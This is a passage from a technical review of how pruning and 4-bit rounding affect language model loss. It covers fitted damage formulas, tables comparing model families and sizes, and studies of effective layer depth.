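where $A$ is the predicted increase at 30% sparsity and $\gamma$ is 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for programming. Damage therefore rises steeply, and doubling the sparsity makes it about 13 times larger for mathematics and 8 times for programming. No such curve worked for general questions, because pruning sometimes lowered the loss on them. At 30% sparsity, for instance, it fell by 0.79 nats in Qwen3-4B. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers, and in four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B where it fell, the number of exactly correct answers did not rise.

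The value of $A$ depends on the model's size, its number of training tokens and its loss before pruning. Cheng and colleagues fitted it on nine Pythia checkpoints, covering three sizes from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights and three training lengths from 34 to 300 billion tokens. Their coefficients for mathematics imply the following changes in $A$ when the other two inputs stay the same:

| Change in the model | Change in predicted damage at 30% sparsity |
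|---|---|
| Twice as many weights | +0.16 nats |
| Twice as many training tokens | +0.23 nats |
| Initial loss lower by 0.1 nats | −0.23 nats |

The coefficients are useful for prediction, but they don't isolate the effect of size or training length, because extra weights and tokens also lower the initial loss. If doubling the tokens lowered the initial loss by 0.1 nats, the effect of that drop would cancel the effect of the extra tokens. So the first row isn't evidence that larger models are harder to prune, nor is the second evidence that training fills a network. The formula also has no input for the learning rate, which was lower in the later Pythia checkpoints.

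Knowing a model's size and training length did little to improve predictions for new models. On three new checkpoints, the formula's average error was about 0.24 nats for both mathematics and programming. A single median curve that ignored both inputs had errors of 0.28 for mathematics and 0.21 for programming. The median curve was more accurate for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, which were outside the range used for fitting. On OLMo 2, predictions using the Pythia coefficients were off by 0.4 to 1.9 nats until Cheng and colleagues refitted the coefficients.

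### Models of the same size

The damage also varied widely among public models. Cheng and colleagues tested twelve, with up to 32 billion weights, and later added two more. The table shows how much loss on mathematics increased for some of them. An increase above about 10 nats means the model has collapsed completely, so differences above that level mean little.

| Model | 30% sparsity | 50% sparsity | Rounding to 4 bits |
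|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 3.49 | 11.21 | 1.99 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.83 | 7.00 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.68 | 17.10 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.04 | 15.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.49 | 4.72 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.68 | 16.06 | 0.94 |
| Muse-30B | 0.17 | 3.53 | 1.58 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

At 30% sparsity, Gemma-3-27B lost about 400 times as much as OLMo-3-32B, a model of similar size. Larger Qwen3 models generally tolerated more pruning, but among the Gemma 3 models, tolerance improved up to 12 billion weights and then fell sharply at 27 billion. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model's family matters more than its size, but they did not investigate which features of the data or training recipe cause the differences.

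The last column gives another reason not to treat rounding results as evidence about pruning. Rounding did less damage to each larger Gemma 3 model, but pruning did the most damage to the 27-billion-weight one. Rounding to 4 bits did nine times as much damage to Muse-30B as deleting 30% of its weights, while in Gemma-3-27B pruning did twelve times as much damage as rounding.

Some of the differences between model families come from the pruning method. Deleting half the weights by magnitude raised the loss of Gemma-3-4B by 7.00 nats and that of Qwen3-4B by 1.31. Deleting half with Wanda raised them by 0.48 and 0.19. Gemma's loss therefore rose about five times as much as Qwen's under magnitude pruning, but only two and a half times as much under Wanda. (Wanda also left the models' input and output tables intact, which magnitude pruning did not.) So a model that seems to have little spare capacity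 may be one in which a weight's size is a poor measure of its importance.

Other pruning methods also work better on some model families than others. *QK-Wanda* (2026) tests a version of Wanda that accounts for how two sets of attention weights interact. At 80% sparsity, this version improved average accuracy by 5 to 8 points in the three Llama 2 models tested but worsened perplexity in all four sizes of Llama 3.

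### The share of layers in use

Another way to examine whether larger models have more spare capacity is to look at how they use their depth. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with the stream itself. In roughly the first half of a model, many layers partly cancel what is already in the stream, while later layers mostly reinforce it. Hu and colleagues call this transition point the model's effective depth.

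They also decoded the stream after each layer as if it were the model's final output, and recorded at which layers the prediction came close to the model's actual one. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned models on school mathematics problems.

| Model size | Layers | Effective depth, from what layers add | Effective depth, from early predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% |
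| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% |

The share of layers in effective use hardly changes by the first measure and rises slightly by the second. On the first measure, then, larger models have more weakly used layers only because they have more layers. Neither result suggests that a growing fraction of each larger model is surplus. We would expect a stable share if the design and training recipe determine how a model uses its depth, as in the curse-of-depth account.

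These measures are rough, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can be unstable. In a version of the 1.5-billion-weight model trained to write out long reasoning, effective depth by the second measure was 7% on the same problems and 89% on harder competition problems. A layer that reinforces the existing stream may still be essential, and deleting late layers from other models ruined their predictions of ordinary text.

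### Sizes tested so far

The largest dense models pruned in these studies, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, are now several years old. Researchers pruned both with SparseGPT, as *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) recounts. *QK-Wanda* goes up to Qwen2.5-72B, while Cheng and colleagues' comparison of model families and Hu and colleagues' study of depth both stop at 32 billion weights.

Experiments that vary one factor at a time use much smaller models. Cheng and colleagues fitted their formula on models with at most 1.4 billion weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used models with 160 million weights for most of their own training runs, although they repeated the comparison of learning rates on a model with 7 billion.

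Kimi-K2, the trillion-weight model whose experts Lasby and colleagues pruned, is about 30 times as large as the largest model in Cheng and colleagues' comparison and more than 6,000 times as large as the 160-million-weight model. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, and Cheng and colleagues included only dense ones. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how far they would have to extrapolate the results to cover them.
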